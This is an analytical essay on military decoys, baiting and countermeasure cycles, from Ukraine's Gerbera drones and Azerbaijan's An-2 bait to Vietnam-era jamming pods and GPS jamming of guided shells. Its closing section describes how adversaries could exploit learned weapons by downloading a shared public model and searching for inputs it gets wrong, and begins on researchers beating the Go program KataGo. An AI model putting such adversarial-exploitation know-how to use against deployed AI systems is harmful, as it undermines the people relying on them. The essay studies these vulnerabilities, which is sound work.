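When nearly all Gerberas were unarmed, a crew that recognised one could let it pass. This was never completely safe, because HUR had said in 2024 that some decoys carried a small charge. Now, if even one Gerbera in 50 has a warhead, gun teams and interceptor crews should engage them all. A crew with only expensive missiles should still usually hold fire, unless the drone is heading for a much more valuable target than average, such as a power station.

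In the original decoy game, the battery loses nothing by ignoring a decoy. Suppose the decoy is armed, so that ignoring it loses 2.5 points, while responding still loses 2. Responding is now better against every target, so the crew should always respond rather than vary its choice. But the value of the game falls from −0.75 to −2. The attacker gains even though the crew is choosing correctly, because ignoring a decoy no longer avoids a loss.

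The wreckage does not show how many Gerberas are armed. Russia can keep building most of them without warheads, because arming a few is enough to make Ukrainian crews respond to the rest.

Russia has used a similar trick against aircraft. In January 2026 Ukrainians found Shaheds carrying real shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia uses decoy missiles on Shahed drones* (2026) reported that by March others carried dummy R-60 air-to-air missiles. The real missiles make the dummies more convincing. A Ukrainian defence ministry adviser said the dummies were meant to frighten aircrews and tempt many interceptor teams to chase the same drone.

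### How Ukrainian crews stay hidden

If a decoy reveals a battery's position, the battery can still avoid attack by moving before Russia strikes. Bronk and colleagues found that Ukraine's most effective medium-range defences in 2022 were single SA-11 vehicles, each with its own radar and missiles, that operated apart from the rest of their batteries, appeared briefly to fire and then moved. A Patriot battery needs about 25 minutes or more to move, which makes it harder to relocate during a raid, so its crew takes a greater risk by switching on the radar for a decoy.

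Acoustic sensors track drones without transmitting, so a decoy cannot make them reveal their position, as it can with a radar. Gun teams can also stay dark and silent until the network alerts them to a drone nearby. By 2025 Ukraine had more than 14,000 of these sensors, at $400 to $1,000 each. The whole network cost between $5.6 million and $14 million, no more than three or four PAC-3 missiles. Civilians also report drones through a phone app called ePPO.

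Jet-powered drones give individual crews less warning by sound. If a crew can hear a drone 3 km away, the sound takes almost nine seconds to arrive. The crew then has about 55 seconds before a Shahed flying at 170 km/h is overhead, but only 13 seconds if the drone is a jet flying at 500 km/h. In *With Kyiv's air defense crews as they race to keep up* (Moroziuk, 2026), a soldier near Kyiv said some targets crossed his unit's area in as little as 20 seconds. The network can still warn crews farther along the route.

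Gun teams near Kyiv also have fixed firing sectors to avoid hitting civilians or friendly aircraft. As with missile batteries, these safety limits make the defence easier to predict. Russia could in principle learn them by watching where the teams stop firing.

Faster drone video makes it harder for gun teams to hide, because an operator who can see a team live could attack it within minutes instead of waiting 48 hours. SpaceX blocked Russia's unauthorised Starlink satellite terminals in February 2026, but Russia then fitted drones with radios that pass signals from one aircraft to the next. In *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian presidential adviser explains Russian footage of a strike on a Kyiv business centre. One jet-powered drone hit the building while another circled at nearly 3 km, filming and relaying the control signal. The strike shows that the link worked over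 Kyiv, although the target could not move.

Defenders can also deceive drones with decoys. The War Zone's *Ukrainian Su-25 Struck By Lancet Drone Was An Elaborate Decoy* describes a Russian attack drone hitting a dummy Ukrainian aircraft while a second drone filmed from above. Russian outlets first presented it as a real Su-25. Dummy launchers work in the same way, but they need to look real for longer than a glance. False radio signals like those of the Estonian Mockingbird can help, because a drone may detect them before it sees the vehicle.

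### Ukrainian attacks on Russian defences

Ukraine has also used decoys, including the American MALD. Euromaidan Press' *Russians discover Ukraine uses decoy drones, just like them* quotes Russian channels that accuse Ukraine of copying Russia's Gerbera decoy. One channel says the decoys also make Russian crews waste single-use interceptor drones. Russian sources have also reported Ukrainian balloons. These reports come from the side under attack, so the use of decoys is plausible, but they do not show how many missiles Russia fired at the decoys.

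Ukraine's direct attacks on Russian radars and launchers are better documented. Militarnyi's *USF Strike Russian Air Defense, Hitting 8 Radar Systems* (2026) reported that drones hit three radars in Crimea and five in the Russian regions of Krasnodar and Rostov on 23 August 2026, as well as a Tor missile system, a Pantsir gun-and-missile system and S-400 positions. Earlier that month, Zhuravlov (2026) reported on the Ukrainian news site DSnews that Ukraine's military intelligence agency (HUR) claimed to have hit two S-400 launchers in Crimea. Militarnyi also reported strikes on two S-300 launchers and a Pantsir in September (*Ukrainian Drones Destroy Two S-300 Launchers and Pantsir Air Defense System*, 2026) and on another Pantsir in late November (*Raid Regiment Destroyed Russian Pantsir-S1 Air Defense System*, 2026).

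The August report relies on footage released by the commander of the Ukrainian drone forces. Video from an attacking drone can identify a radar and show that the drone reached it, but it usually ends at impact, and a hit may destroy a radar or only put it out of action for a few days. The still that Militarnyi published had also been enhanced with AI, so its details can't be used to assess the damage.

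The footage also does not show that Ukraine exploited a fixed response. Ukraine may have located a radar by provoking its crew into transmitting, but it could also have used satellites, agents or earlier reconnaissance flights. A large radar that stays in one place is vulnerable even if its crew behaves unpredictably.

UNITED24 Media's *Russia Turned Crimea Into a Missile Launchpad; Ukraine Is Now Dismantling It* argues that strikes on air defences open gaps that let Ukraine attack Russian launch sites before they fire. This is plausible, because each lost radar leaves the others with more airspace to cover. But Ukraine had already hit 27 energy sites in Crimea, other occupied areas and Russia in the week before the August radar strikes.

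The order was similar at Sochi. *Ukraine hit the radar that guards Sochi* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drones burned two fuel depots about ten days before the Ukrainian military said it had hit the radar guarding the city, so the radar strike cannot explain that earlier success. To measure the strike's effect, an analyst would need to know how many drones Ukraine sent towards Sochi before and after it, and how many arrived.

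## Drones against air and border defences in the Middle East and the Caucasus

In autumn 2020 Azerbaijan fought Armenia for 44 days over Nagorno-Karabakh, a mountainous region inside Azerbaijan that Armenian forces had held since 1994. Azerbaijan flew old An-2 crop-dusting biplanes over Armenian lines to make missile crews reveal themselves, as Israel had done with decoys over the Bekaa Valley in 1982. Russia used a similar idea four years later when it filled its raids with Gerberas. Most of the later attacks in the Middle East that some commentators have also described as baiting did not depend on a reaction from the defence.

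### Crop dusters over Nagorno-Karabakh

Azerbaijan expected Armenian crews to keep their radars off until a threat appeared, then switch them on and fire. Soylu, in *Azerbaijan-Armenia conflict*, quotes a Turkish analyst who describes this as a Russian practice that the Armenians shared. Azerbaijan may have known of this practice from its own air defence, which also used Soviet-designed missiles.

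A senior official told Soylu that Azerbaijan had trouble finding Armenia's hidden S-300 long-range missile systems. An An-2 plane, which cost no more than $100,000, looked like a military drone on radar, so the crews activated their systems. Israeli-built Harops, drones that circle before diving onto a target, then struck the S-300s.

Some of the An-2s carried bombs. Fogel and Mathewson (2021) think the bombs were meant to ensure that the Armenians fired, the same effect Russia later got by arming some Gerberas.

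The Armenians soon understood that the aircraft were unmanned. On 1 October, the fifth day of the war, their military spokesperson said they had shot down an An-2 from which no pilot had ejected. On 12 October they announced that they had hit another, which they described as a drone. So they kept firing after recognising the trick, which may have been sensible if they could not tell which An-2s carried bombs.

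Accounts differ on how Azerbaijan flew the An-2s. The Azerbaijani news agency Turan (2021) describes them as remote-controlled. But *Fresh footage reveals Azerbaijan's tactic behind AN-2 deployment* (2021), from an Armenian outlet, describes an official Azerbaijani video of two pilots parachuting out of one, apparently after setting its course. An operator could steer a remote-controlled An-2 towards a suspected battery but would have no control over one that its pilots had abandoned. Azerbaijan may have used both methods.

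Satellite images showed 61 An-2s at Yevlakh airfield on 28 August and 26 on 3 October, so 35 had left. Oryx (2020), a group that counts destroyed equipment from photographs and videos, lists 11 lost An-2s and 39 lost Armenian surface-to-air missile systems, 34 of them destroyed. Turkish TB2 attack drones destroyed 19 of the 34, and Harops and similar weapons destroyed 11.

These counts are minimums, but they are more reliable than official claims. *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War* (Hecht, 2022) reports that Azerbaijan claimed 61 air-defence targets by 7 October, cut the total to 27 two days later and claimed 73 by the war's end.

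### How much the bait explains

The images usually show which weapon hit a battery but not how Azerbaijan found the battery. Grasser, in *44 days over Nagorno-Karabakh*, writes that Azerbaijan attacked sites it had identified before the war and used An-2s to find others. Grasser does not know how Azerbaijan located the batteries that fired, but suggests that its Israeli counter-artillery radars could have traced a missile back to the launcher.

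The first method may have mattered more. In The National's *Azerbaijan fixes up captured Armenian tanks from Nagorno-Karabakh war*, a former Armenian commander recalled losing half of the anti-aircraft force on the first morning, which would have left little time to use bait to find batteries. In Report's *Azerbaijan uses AN-2 planes to locate Armenian S-300 missiles in Karabakh war* (2021), a colonel in Azerbaijan's border service, which flew the An-2s, instead credits the planes with exposing S-300s and other systems "from day one". But the colonel was praising the service at a victory anniversary, and Grasser dates the strikes on the S-300s around Stepanakert, the region's capital, to between 6 and 9 October.

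Jamming is another explanation. Whelan, in *The 2020 Nagorno Karabakh War*, notes that videos show drones destroying Armenian air-defence systems that never fired back, although their radars were still turning. Whelan attributes this to electronic warfare, reportedly including a Turkish jammer called KORAL. The crews might have switched on their radars in response to an An-2, but the radars might already have been on.

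Most Armenian batteries could do little against the TB2 even without jamming. Hecht argues that the longer-range systems were built for larger, faster targets and that the short-range ones could not reach the TB2. Only about six modern Tor systems posed a real threat. A silent battery might therefore have survived longer, but it would not have protected Armenian troops from the drones.

Azerbaijan destroyed one Tor without provoking it. A drone watched from a safe distance until the crew folded the antenna and drove into a garage, and then other drones attacked the building. Any crew eventually has to stop for rest or maintenance, and a drone that can stay overhead for hours can wait until they do.

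The drones' endurance also made Armenia's decoys less effective. Armenian troops placed a few dummy launchers beside real ones. Whelan thinks this would have suited a defence against fast jets, whose pilots have only moments to choose a target. Drone operators had time to tell the dummies from the real launchers.

### The Iranian drone of February 2018

Before dawn on 10 February 2018 an Israeli helicopter shot down an Iranian drone that had entered Israel from Syria. Eight Israeli F-16s then attacked the Syrian air base that Israel said the drone had come from. Syrian crews fired at them, and a missile brought down one F-16, whose two airmen survived. It was the first Israeli jet lost to enemy fire since 1982.

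In a briefing with Saab and colleagues for the Middle East Institute in Washington, Charles Lister called this an apparent "bait and trap". In his reading, Iran expected Israel to retaliate and Syria had its missiles ready. His evidence was the unusually large wave of at least 24 missiles aimed at one aircraft.

The timing of the Syrian fire counts against a trap. The National Interest's *The February 2018 Air War between Israel, Syria and Iran* reports that the Syrian defences were slow to react and opened fire only when Israeli weapons were well on their way or already hitting. Crews waiting in ambush should have fired sooner, though they might have held back to keep their radars hidden. The number of missiles is also less striking than it first seems, because only 13 of the 27 that Israel later counted were fired at the first eight aircraft, and the rest at later flights.

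Iran also had little chance to learn how Israel would respond to a drone crossing the border. An Israeli spokesman quoted by the United States Institute of Peace said that no Iranian drone had done so since the Syrian war began in 2011. Israel had bombed targets in Syria before, so Iran could have guessed that Israel would retaliate, but not when, where or with how many aircraft.

The drone was also an odd choice for bait, because bait has to be seen and this was a copy of an American stealth drone. Israel says it tracked the drone from launch, but Iran may have hoped the drone would go undetected. *Israel's Engagement in Syria* (Valensi, Magen and Shine, 2018) offers two possible explanations: a secret test of Iran's intelligence capability, or a deliberate provocation to change the rules between the two countries. Even a deliberate provocation would not require a plan to shoot down an aircraft.

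If this was a trap, it also led to heavy Syrian losses. CSIS's *Israel Strikes Iranian, Syrian Assets* (2018) says that Israel attacked a dozen more targets that day, including three air-defence batteries, and reportedly destroyed half of Syria's active air defences. Iran denied that there had been a drone at all, and neither side has produced orders or messages that would support the trap theory. The Israeli air force blamed the loss of the aircraft partly on the crew, who had stayed high to check the results of the strike and did not evade properly. Ordinary air defence and a crew's mistake explain the known facts at least as well as a trap does.

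### The cameras and remote guns on the Gaza border

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, broke through a border barrier that Israel guarded largely with cameras, sensors and remote-controlled guns. The Israeli army's inquiry found that confidence in the barrier had led commanders to station fewer troops there, according to Ynetnews.

The attack exploited at least one drill, in which soldiers take shelter under rocket fire. Hamas had fired rockets at the area for years and could be fairly sure of this reaction, so it opened with a heavy barrage. The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed* reports troops' accounts that the rockets forced them to hide, which left the army blind, while drones and snipers quickly disabled the cameras and guns.

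Hamas also exploited a planning assumption. According to the German broadcaster DW, the inquiry found that Israeli planners expected a ground attack at up to eight points, while Hamas had more than 60 routes.

Captured documents and interrogations indicate that Hamas began discussing a large attack after the 2014 war and considered carrying it out in May 2021, according to DW. Hamas also rehearsed in view of the defenders. JNS cites an Israeli report that the army knew of repeated attempts to blow up the fence and dismissed them as a "provocation". As with Egypt's exercises before October 1973, each harmless rehearsal made the next one less alarming. Army lookouts reported unusual movements, but their superiors did not work out what the movements meant, according to Israel National News.

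The drones' share of the damage is uncertain. A source told Israel Hayom (2025) that Hamas's suicide drones, which were supposed to destroy the defences along the fence, did no significant damage. That claim could be consistent with the troops' accounts if snipers, or smaller drones dropping explosives, disabled most of the cameras and guns.

The sequence of events is better documented than in most cases from other wars. Ynetnews' *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts* reports that the investigator for the army base at Nahal Oz had video from the attackers' body cameras, Hamas drones, armoured vehicles and security cameras. One attacker's recording lasted almost two hours. The evidence for what Hamas expected is weaker, because it comes partly from prisoners, who may have said what their interrogators wanted to hear. The army was also investigating itself, although its findings are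 unflattering.

### Iran's drones and missiles, 2024 to 2026

In April 2024 Iran attacked Israel directly for the first time, with about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles by Israel's count. It launched the drones hours before the ballistic missiles. A drone flying at 170 km/h needs about six hours to cover 1,000 km, and a ballistic missile needs roughly ten minutes, so Iran had to launch the drones first if it wanted everything to arrive together. The launch order alone therefore doesn't show that the drones were meant to draw fire.

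The drones also gave Israel and its partners hours of warning, and the defenders reported stopping 99 per cent of the attack. That October Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles without drones, and considerably more got through. The comparison is imperfect because the second attack included more ballistic missiles, but it provides no evidence that the slow drones helped the missiles get through in April.

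A larger war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States launched Operation Epic Fury against Iran. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* that within about a month Iran had struck radars, satellite communications and aircraft at seven or more American bases in five Gulf states. American commanders said that Iranian launches had fallen by more than 90 per cent by late March, but the remaining attacks concentrated on these targets. An analyst told Scanlon that the pattern suggested deliberate doctrine.

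Like Ukraine's strikes on large Russian radars, these depended on where things were rather than on how crews behaved.

By July Iran was combining attack drones with advanced ballistic missiles. *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026) cites an anonymous American official who said this mixture had overwhelmed American defences. The official also described the missiles as very fast, resistant to jamming and in some cases steerable, so they might have got through without the drones.

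American forces were short of interceptors too. Reuters' *What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026) reports that the war had drained American and Gulf stocks. According to Turse's source, crews had begun letting some missiles and drones through when they judged that a strike would not endanger American lives.

This rule saves interceptors, but Iran could learn it. If crews hold fire when a missile seems to be heading for empty ground, an attacker could aim a steerable missile there and turn it towards a base late in its flight. There is no report that Iran has done this.

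The main claims about the 2026 attacks vary in how well they are supported:

| Claim | Source | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Iran damaged an E-3 radar aircraft and five tankers in Saudi Arabia in March | Scanlon | Strong; American officials confirmed the tanker damage |
| Iran struck radars and communications at seven or more American bases | Scanlon | Good for the strikes, weaker for how long each radar was out of action |
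| Mixed attacks overwhelmed American defences in July | Turse | One anonymous official, though the deaths of three soldiers in Jordan are confirmed |
| Drones attacked American radars and air defences in Kuwait and Bahrain in July | PressTV's *Iran launches new drone attacks on US radar, air defense systems* (2026) | Iranian state media only |
| Iran "dismantled" the American military network in the Gulf | PressTV's *Through lens of satellite imagery* (2026) | Iranian state media only; American forces were still operating from the region in July |

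These reports fit saturation and attacks on fixed targets better than the tactic of sending drones ahead to make crews switch on their radars. None of them shows that Iran used that tactic.

### Baited, disabled or flooded

Armenian crews could have made the decoys less effective by letting some lone An-2s pass or by moving as soon as they had fired. Neither change would have required new equipment, and the only risk was that an aircraft they ignored carried a bomb.

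Snipers could hit the cameras on the Gaza border however the soldiers behind them responded, so Israel needed a second way to see and shoot when the first failed, such as more troops near the fence with shelters they could fight from. Remote control had made the weakness worse, because even a working gun is useless when its operator cannot see.

A defence flooded with targets, as the American one reportedly was in July, can run out of interceptors even if its crews vary when they fire. Moving aircraft and radars more often would help against strikes on known positions, but the largest radars cannot move.

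Baiting is also the hardest of the three to prove, because an analyst has to show what the attacker intended and how the defender reacted. The evidence is strongest for the An-2s, and includes wrecks, satellite images and videos of Armenian crews shooting them down. But neither Oryx nor Grasser matches a particular An-2 to a battery that Azerbaijan then destroyed.

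## How long fixed countermeasures lasted

Armenian troops realised within five days that the An-2s were unmanned but kept firing at them. An opponent can understand a trick long before finding a way to counter it. In the table below, a counter is any device or tactic that clearly reduced the effect in combat, even without ending it.

| Device or rule | First used | Opponent understood it | Counter in service | How the opponent learned |
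|---|---|---|---|---|
| German night-fighter boxes | By October 1941 | By May 1942 | 30 May 1942 | Captured radar, reactions to reconnaissance flights |
| British bomber stream | 30 May 1942 | Unclear | August 1943 | Radar tracking |
| Allied 10 cm radar | Early 1943 | Soon after March 1943 (air force), six months later (navy) | April 1944 | Captured set |
| Window | 24 July 1943 | Before first use | August 1943 | Own research |
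| German T-5 torpedo | August 1943 | Before first use | End of September 1943 | Spies, prisoners |
| Shrike missile | Spring 1966 | Unclear | Early 1967 | Combat |
| American jamming pods | September 1966 | Unclear | November 1967 | Combat |
| Phantoms disguised as F-105s | 2 January 1967 | Same day | By August 1967 | Combat |
| B-52 routes to Hanoi | December 1972 | Within three nights | Within three nights | Watching the raids |
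| Egyptian anti-tank ambushes | 6 October 1973 | Within days | About 10 October 1973 | Combat |
| SA-6 missile against Israel | October 1973 | Unclear | June 1982 | Recorded signals, drones |
| An-2 bait | Autumn 2020 | 1 October 2020 | None during the war | No pilot ejected |
| Excalibur guided shell | 2022 | Unclear | By July 2023 | Unclear |
| JDAM guided bomb in Ukraine | February 2023 | Within weeks | Within weeks | Unclear |
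| Ukrainian interceptor drones | 2025, at scale by spring 2026 | Unclear | June to July 2026 | Unclear |

The quickest responses were mostly changes of tactics, which don't require manufacturing. New equipment usually took longer, although equipment to counter the T-5 torpedo came quickly. U-boats waited about a year for a receiver that could detect the new radar, and Israel took almost nine years to find a reliable way of attacking the SA-6.

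### The acoustic torpedo of 1943

Three U-boats took Germany's first homing torpedo, the T-4, to sea in March 1943. The T-5 replaced it in August, and U-boats first used the new torpedo widely in September, against North Atlantic convoy escorts. By the end of that month, transatlantic escorts had an American noisemaker to tow behind them. The British had built a similar device, Foxer.

The Allies' counter came about a month after the torpedo, but intelligence about the weapon had let them start work before the first sinkings. They had also developed a homing torpedo of their own, so they already knew the principle.

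The noisemaker worked because the T-5 always steered towards the loudest sound. Suppose a noisemaker is ten times as powerful as the ship's propellers and trails 200 m behind them. If sound weakens with the square of the distance, the propellers are louder to a torpedo coming from astern only within about 48 m of them, and to one coming from ahead only within about 92 m. Otherwise the torpedo steers towards the noisemaker, which is too small to hit easily, and circles it until the battery runs down. With a range of 5,700 m at 24 knots, the battery lasts less than eight minutes after launch.

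The noise made the escort safer from the torpedo, but it also drowned out the ship's sonar and made the submarine harder to find. German engineers designed a successor, the T-11, to overcome the noisemaker, but the war ended before they had finished testing it. By then the countermeasure had lasted 19 months.

### Jamming pods and the SA-2

American jamming pods gave no early advantage over North Vietnam. Fighters had little room inside for jammers, so the U.S. Air Force put them in a pod under the wing. Nalty records in the official history *Electronic Countermeasures in the Air War Against North Vietnam* that the first model failed in the spring of 1965 because its internal parts could not withstand high speeds and its shape twisted the aircraft's wing tips.

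A stronger version of the pod went through combat trials from 26 September to 8 October 1966. It filled the SA-2's guidance radar with noise. A single jammer still reveals its direction, so four aircraft flew well apart. Their overlapping noise hid their distance and exact bearing.

On the last day of the trials, one flight of four F-105s provided a rough comparison between aircraft with and without working pods. The leader's pods failed, and the second aircraft, a late replacement, had none. Both met intense gunfire, and a missile chased the leader. The other two, whose pods worked, met only light to moderate fire. Over a longer period, the North Vietnamese went from shooting down one aircraft for every 35 missiles to one for every 60. Air Force loss rates in the same region were four times as high without pods as with them, though Nalty warns that targets, weather and experience had also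 changed.

By the spring of 1967 the North Vietnamese defence was close to failure. The missile crews responded in several ways:

- They aimed at the centre of the noise, and worked out its distance by comparing bearings from radars in different places.
- They shifted some guidance radars to a slightly lower frequency, outside the band that the pods covered.
- They took early tracking data from other radars and kept the guidance radar ready but silent. When it came on, it was already sending pulses at the faster rate used for a launch. American warning receivers had relied on hearing the rate double 30 to 40 seconds before launch.

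In November 1967 SA-2s shot down eight aircraft in four days. At one aircraft per 60 missiles, that would have taken about 480 missiles, roughly twice what the crews fired in an average month. But American pilots had helped the crews by habitually bunching together on bombing missions directed by ground radar. They did this to drop their bombs in a tighter pattern, and it made the source of the jamming noise easier to aim at.

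The Americans spread out their formations and retuned the pods. In December they also began jamming the beacon that let the ground radar follow the missile. The crew could not steer a missile they could not track, even if they knew where the target was. Up to 1 April 1968, the North Vietnamese fired almost 500 missiles at F-105s on anti-missile missions and shot down three. Two of those three had been jamming the radar's tracking beam instead of the beacon.

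Some crews had meanwhile started aiming by eye, which Nalty dates to 1968 and Werrell to autumn 1967. This also allowed ambushes, in which one battery transmitted to hold the pilots' attention while another tracked them optically and fired from an unexpected direction.

The pods had worked well for about a year before the bad week in November, and the Americans recovered within weeks. Nobody knows how long beacon jamming would have lasted, because on 1 April President Johnson stopped the bombing of most of North Vietnam.

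### Guided shells in Ukraine

The Excalibur, an American 155 mm artillery shell, steers towards its target using GPS satellite signals, which are easy to jam. A jammer 20 km from the shell is about a thousand times closer than the satellite, so at equal transmitted power its signal arrives about a million times as strong.

Patt (2024) testified to a committee of the U.S. Congress on 13 March 2024 that Excalibur's success rate had fallen from 70 to 6 per cent in six weeks. A footnote in the testimony, *Too Critical to Fail*, credits Jack Watling of RUSI but cites no document or data.

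Ukrainian records support the low figure better than the six-week decline. Confidential assessments obtained by The Washington Post put the shells' success rate above 50 per cent in early 2023 and below 10 per cent several months later. Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine* gives a high of 55 per cent, then 7 per cent in July and 6 per cent in August. Ukrainian gunners first fired the shells in 2022, so the shells kept much of their accuracy into the following year. Six weeks might describe one part of the front after jammers arrived there, but the testimony does not include that qualification.

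The starting figure has also changed in retelling. Euromaidan Press' *How Russia cracked NATO's advanced weapons in Ukraine* reports an Austrian officer's claim of a fall from 95 to 6 per cent, and applies it to precision-guided munitions in general.

The 6 per cent figure is uncertain because the assessments relied on people seeing the shells land. According to the assessments, Ukraine fired far fewer shells later on, and many went unobserved. If 30 per cent of shells hit but observers see only one shot in five, they can confirm hits for only 6 per cent of the shells fired. It is not clear whether the Ukrainians counted unobserved shots as misses. Jamming may also not explain the whole loss of accuracy, because some guided shells from other countries became less accurate too, although they did not use GPS.

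JDAM, a kit that adds satellite guidance to ordinary bombs, had more mixed results. It surprised Russia in February 2023, but within weeks bombs were missing by 65 feet to about three-quarters of a mile. Improved kits arrived in May, but Russia then added more jamming, and accuracy reached its lowest point in July. The hit rate was still above 60 per cent for much of the year. Nearly 90 per cent of GBU-39s, another type of bomb, hit their targets, but Ukraine had received them only in November 2023 and the assessments ended the following April.

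The United States stopped supplying Excalibur shells around the end of 2023, but guided artillery has not disappeared. In October 2026, Militarnyi's *Ukraine May Procure Vulcano Precision-Guided Artillery Shells for Long-Range Guns* reported that Ukraine might buy another long-range 155 mm shell after signing a memorandum with the German company Diehl Defence.

Jamming can lose its effect too. Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026) reports that Russian guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026, which researchers attribute to modernised satellite navigation.

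### A formula for the pace of attacks

One group of researchers has tried to put a number on this kind of contest. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, used the dates on which insurgents killed coalition troops in Afghanistan and Iraq. Their formula for each province is

τₙ = τ₁ × n⁻ᵇ

Here τ₁ is the number of days between the first two fatal days, and τₙ is the *n*th such interval. The intervals stay the same if *b* is zero, shorten if it is positive and lengthen if it is negative. With a first interval of 100 days and *b* = 0.5, the fourth interval is 50 days, the 25th is 20 and the 100th is 10.

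In this explanation, the insurgents' lead over the military changes like a running total of coin tosses, where heads adds one and tails subtracts one. After *n* tosses, the total is typically the square root of *n* away from zero. If attacks become more frequent in proportion to the lead, the intervals between them shrink with the square root of *n*, which gives *b* = 0.5. If the insurgents improved steadily without an effective response, *b* would be 1, and if the military kept matching them, it would be near zero.

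The researchers also found that *b* rose with the first interval in Afghan provinces, roughly as *b* = 0.91 log₁₀ τ₁ − 1.25. This lets them forecast later attacks from the first two fatal days alone:

| | First interval of 50 days (*b* ≈ 0.30) | First interval of 200 days (*b* ≈ 0.84) |
|---|---|---|
| 13th interval | 23 days | 23 days |
| 100th interval | 13 days | 4 days |

The forecasts used little input. Those for Kandahar, Kabul and Farah followed the real dates fairly well, sometimes for years, and even the worst forecast elsewhere in Afghanistan was of the right order of magnitude.

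Much of the pattern in the table could also appear without any insurgents learning faster than others. Under the fitted relation, every province reaches an interval of about 23 days near its 13th fatal interval, however long its first was. If provinces tended towards similar levels of violence and differed mainly by chance in their first few attacks, intervals would fall steeply in provinces where the first was long and only slightly where it was short.

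The coin-toss argument also has gaps. The square root describes the average distance that many random walks move from their starting point, while a single province follows only one walk, which might return to zero. About half the provinces had too few fatal days to fit a curve. Johnson and colleagues treat these as places where the military stayed ahead, so the published values of *b* mostly describe places where the insurgents were doing well. They also left out the later period in Iraq, when the intervals lengthened, and suggest restarting the count when a forecast goes wrong, which makes it hard to say what evidence would refute the model.

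Even a reliable *b* would not measure how long a countermeasure lasts, because attacks can also become more frequent when more troops arrive and offer more targets. Johnson and colleagues reject troop increases as the main cause because the timing of the increases fits the curves badly, but they had no count of patrols. The number of insurgents may also have grown. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) uses worldwide data from 1968 to 2007 to look for patterns in the frequency and severity of these organisations' attacks.

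### Cases that leave little record

The comparison across wars has a similar selection problem. Historians can easily date the failure of a device that suddenly stops working, as the pods did in November 1967, but a device that works until the end of a war has no failure date. Suppose an army has ten devices, of which five fail after three months and five still work when the war ends after two years. Someone who studies only the failures will conclude that a device lasts three months, but the average is at least 13.5 months.

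American bombers carried the Quail decoy from 1960 to 1978, but it was never used against Soviet crews in war, so its 18 years of service are almost no evidence of how long it would have fooled them. Small habits can also last without attracting attention. After 1968, North Vietnamese missile crews usually fired at American reconnaissance drones for about three weeks, and then fighters took over for two or three. Few general histories would mention this rotation. Nalty thinks it was good training, but it let the Americans concentrate their jamming on one threat at a time.

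Countermeasures that fail very quickly can also go unrecorded. The Pentagon's head of acquisition said of soldiers given a disappointing weapon that "they'll try it three times and then they just throw it aside", according to The Washington Post. Because the table is missing both very short-lived and very long-lived countermeasures, it cannot be used to calculate how long they lasted on average.

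The "understood" column also has gaps because most accounts come from the side that used the device, which rarely knew when the enemy worked it out. *Vietnamese Defense against Aerial Attack* notes that only one substantial report had tried to describe North Vietnam's defence, although there was a large literature on the American air war. Werrell adds that readers are more interested in aircraft than in the weapons that shoot them down.

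### Whether the cycle has become shorter

Patt told Congress that a new weapon in Ukraine is most effective for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear, and that a radio needs reprogramming or replacing after about three months. Patt was arguing for faster software updates in the Pentagon, and short cycles support that argument.

The table only weakly supports the idea that cycles have become shorter. In the Second World War, most counters arrived between about a month and 15 months after first use. In Ukraine, they have taken from a few weeks to about a year. The interval also depends on the starting date. *A war of drones* notes that interceptor drones had proved effective in combat in 2025, so they had about a year before Russia's jet-powered drones arrived in large numbers. Counted from spring 2026, when interceptors were in wide use, the interval is only a few months.

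Better records make recent cycles look faster. The press published monthly success rates for Excalibur within about a year, whereas Nalty's history was secret at first and left out the most sensitive intelligence. Yearly figures for the SA-2 show a smooth decline, which hides the eight losses in four days and the American recovery that followed. Monthly figures for older wars might show many more short cycles.

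Software may still have made some changes faster. Patt says Ukrainian units able to reprogram their own drones succeed about 50 per cent of the time, while those that depend on outside companies struggle to reach 20 per cent. Units that can reprogram their drones may also be better in other ways, so faster updates may not explain the whole difference.

It can also be hard to say when a cycle has ended. RUSI's *Iskander* reports that in areas defended by Patriot, Ukraine intercepted only 15 per cent of Russia's Iskander ballistic missiles in 2024. The rate recovered briefly in mid-2025 and then fell again. An analyst who stopped counting in mid-2025 would have concluded that Ukraine had found a successful counter.

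## Tests on learned systems and which lessons carry over

The cases so far mostly involved crews following procedures or machines running rules engineers had written. Some critics expect enemies to exploit autonomous weapons in the same way, including weapons that learn their behaviour through training. Armies publish few tests of such weapons, so the most detailed evidence comes from games, especially the board game Go.

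### The claim about autonomous weapons

Paul Scharre, a former U.S. Army Ranger at the think tank CNAS, warned in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that an enemy could manipulate an autonomous weapon's behaviour, and that copies of the same weapon could all fail in the same way. Leys discusses spoofing and "behavioral hacking" of such weapons during a crisis in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*.

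*Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes how this "dangerous predictability" could arise. A given task often has only one "best" model. Developers can save money by adapting a public model, but this usually changes only a small part of the network. An enemy can download the same model, search for inputs that it gets wrong, and expect the weapon to get many of them wrong too.

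Other critics complain that learned systems are too unpredictable. The digital-rights group EFF (2018) applied that criticism to reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial, error and reward. Arthur Holland Michel examined the problem in *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), a report for the UN disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox*, which cites Holland Michel, warns that a system that behaves predictably in simulation may behave unexpectedly in the field, where it meets deception and changing conditions.

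The same weapon can be predictable to an enemy and still surprise its owner. A trained network usually gives the same output for the same input, so an enemy who finds an input that it gets wrong can use that input repeatedly. The owner is surprised because nobody on the owner's side had tried it.

### How researchers beat a superhuman Go program

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, a public program that plays far better than any human, learned mainly by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, then searches through ways the game might continue.

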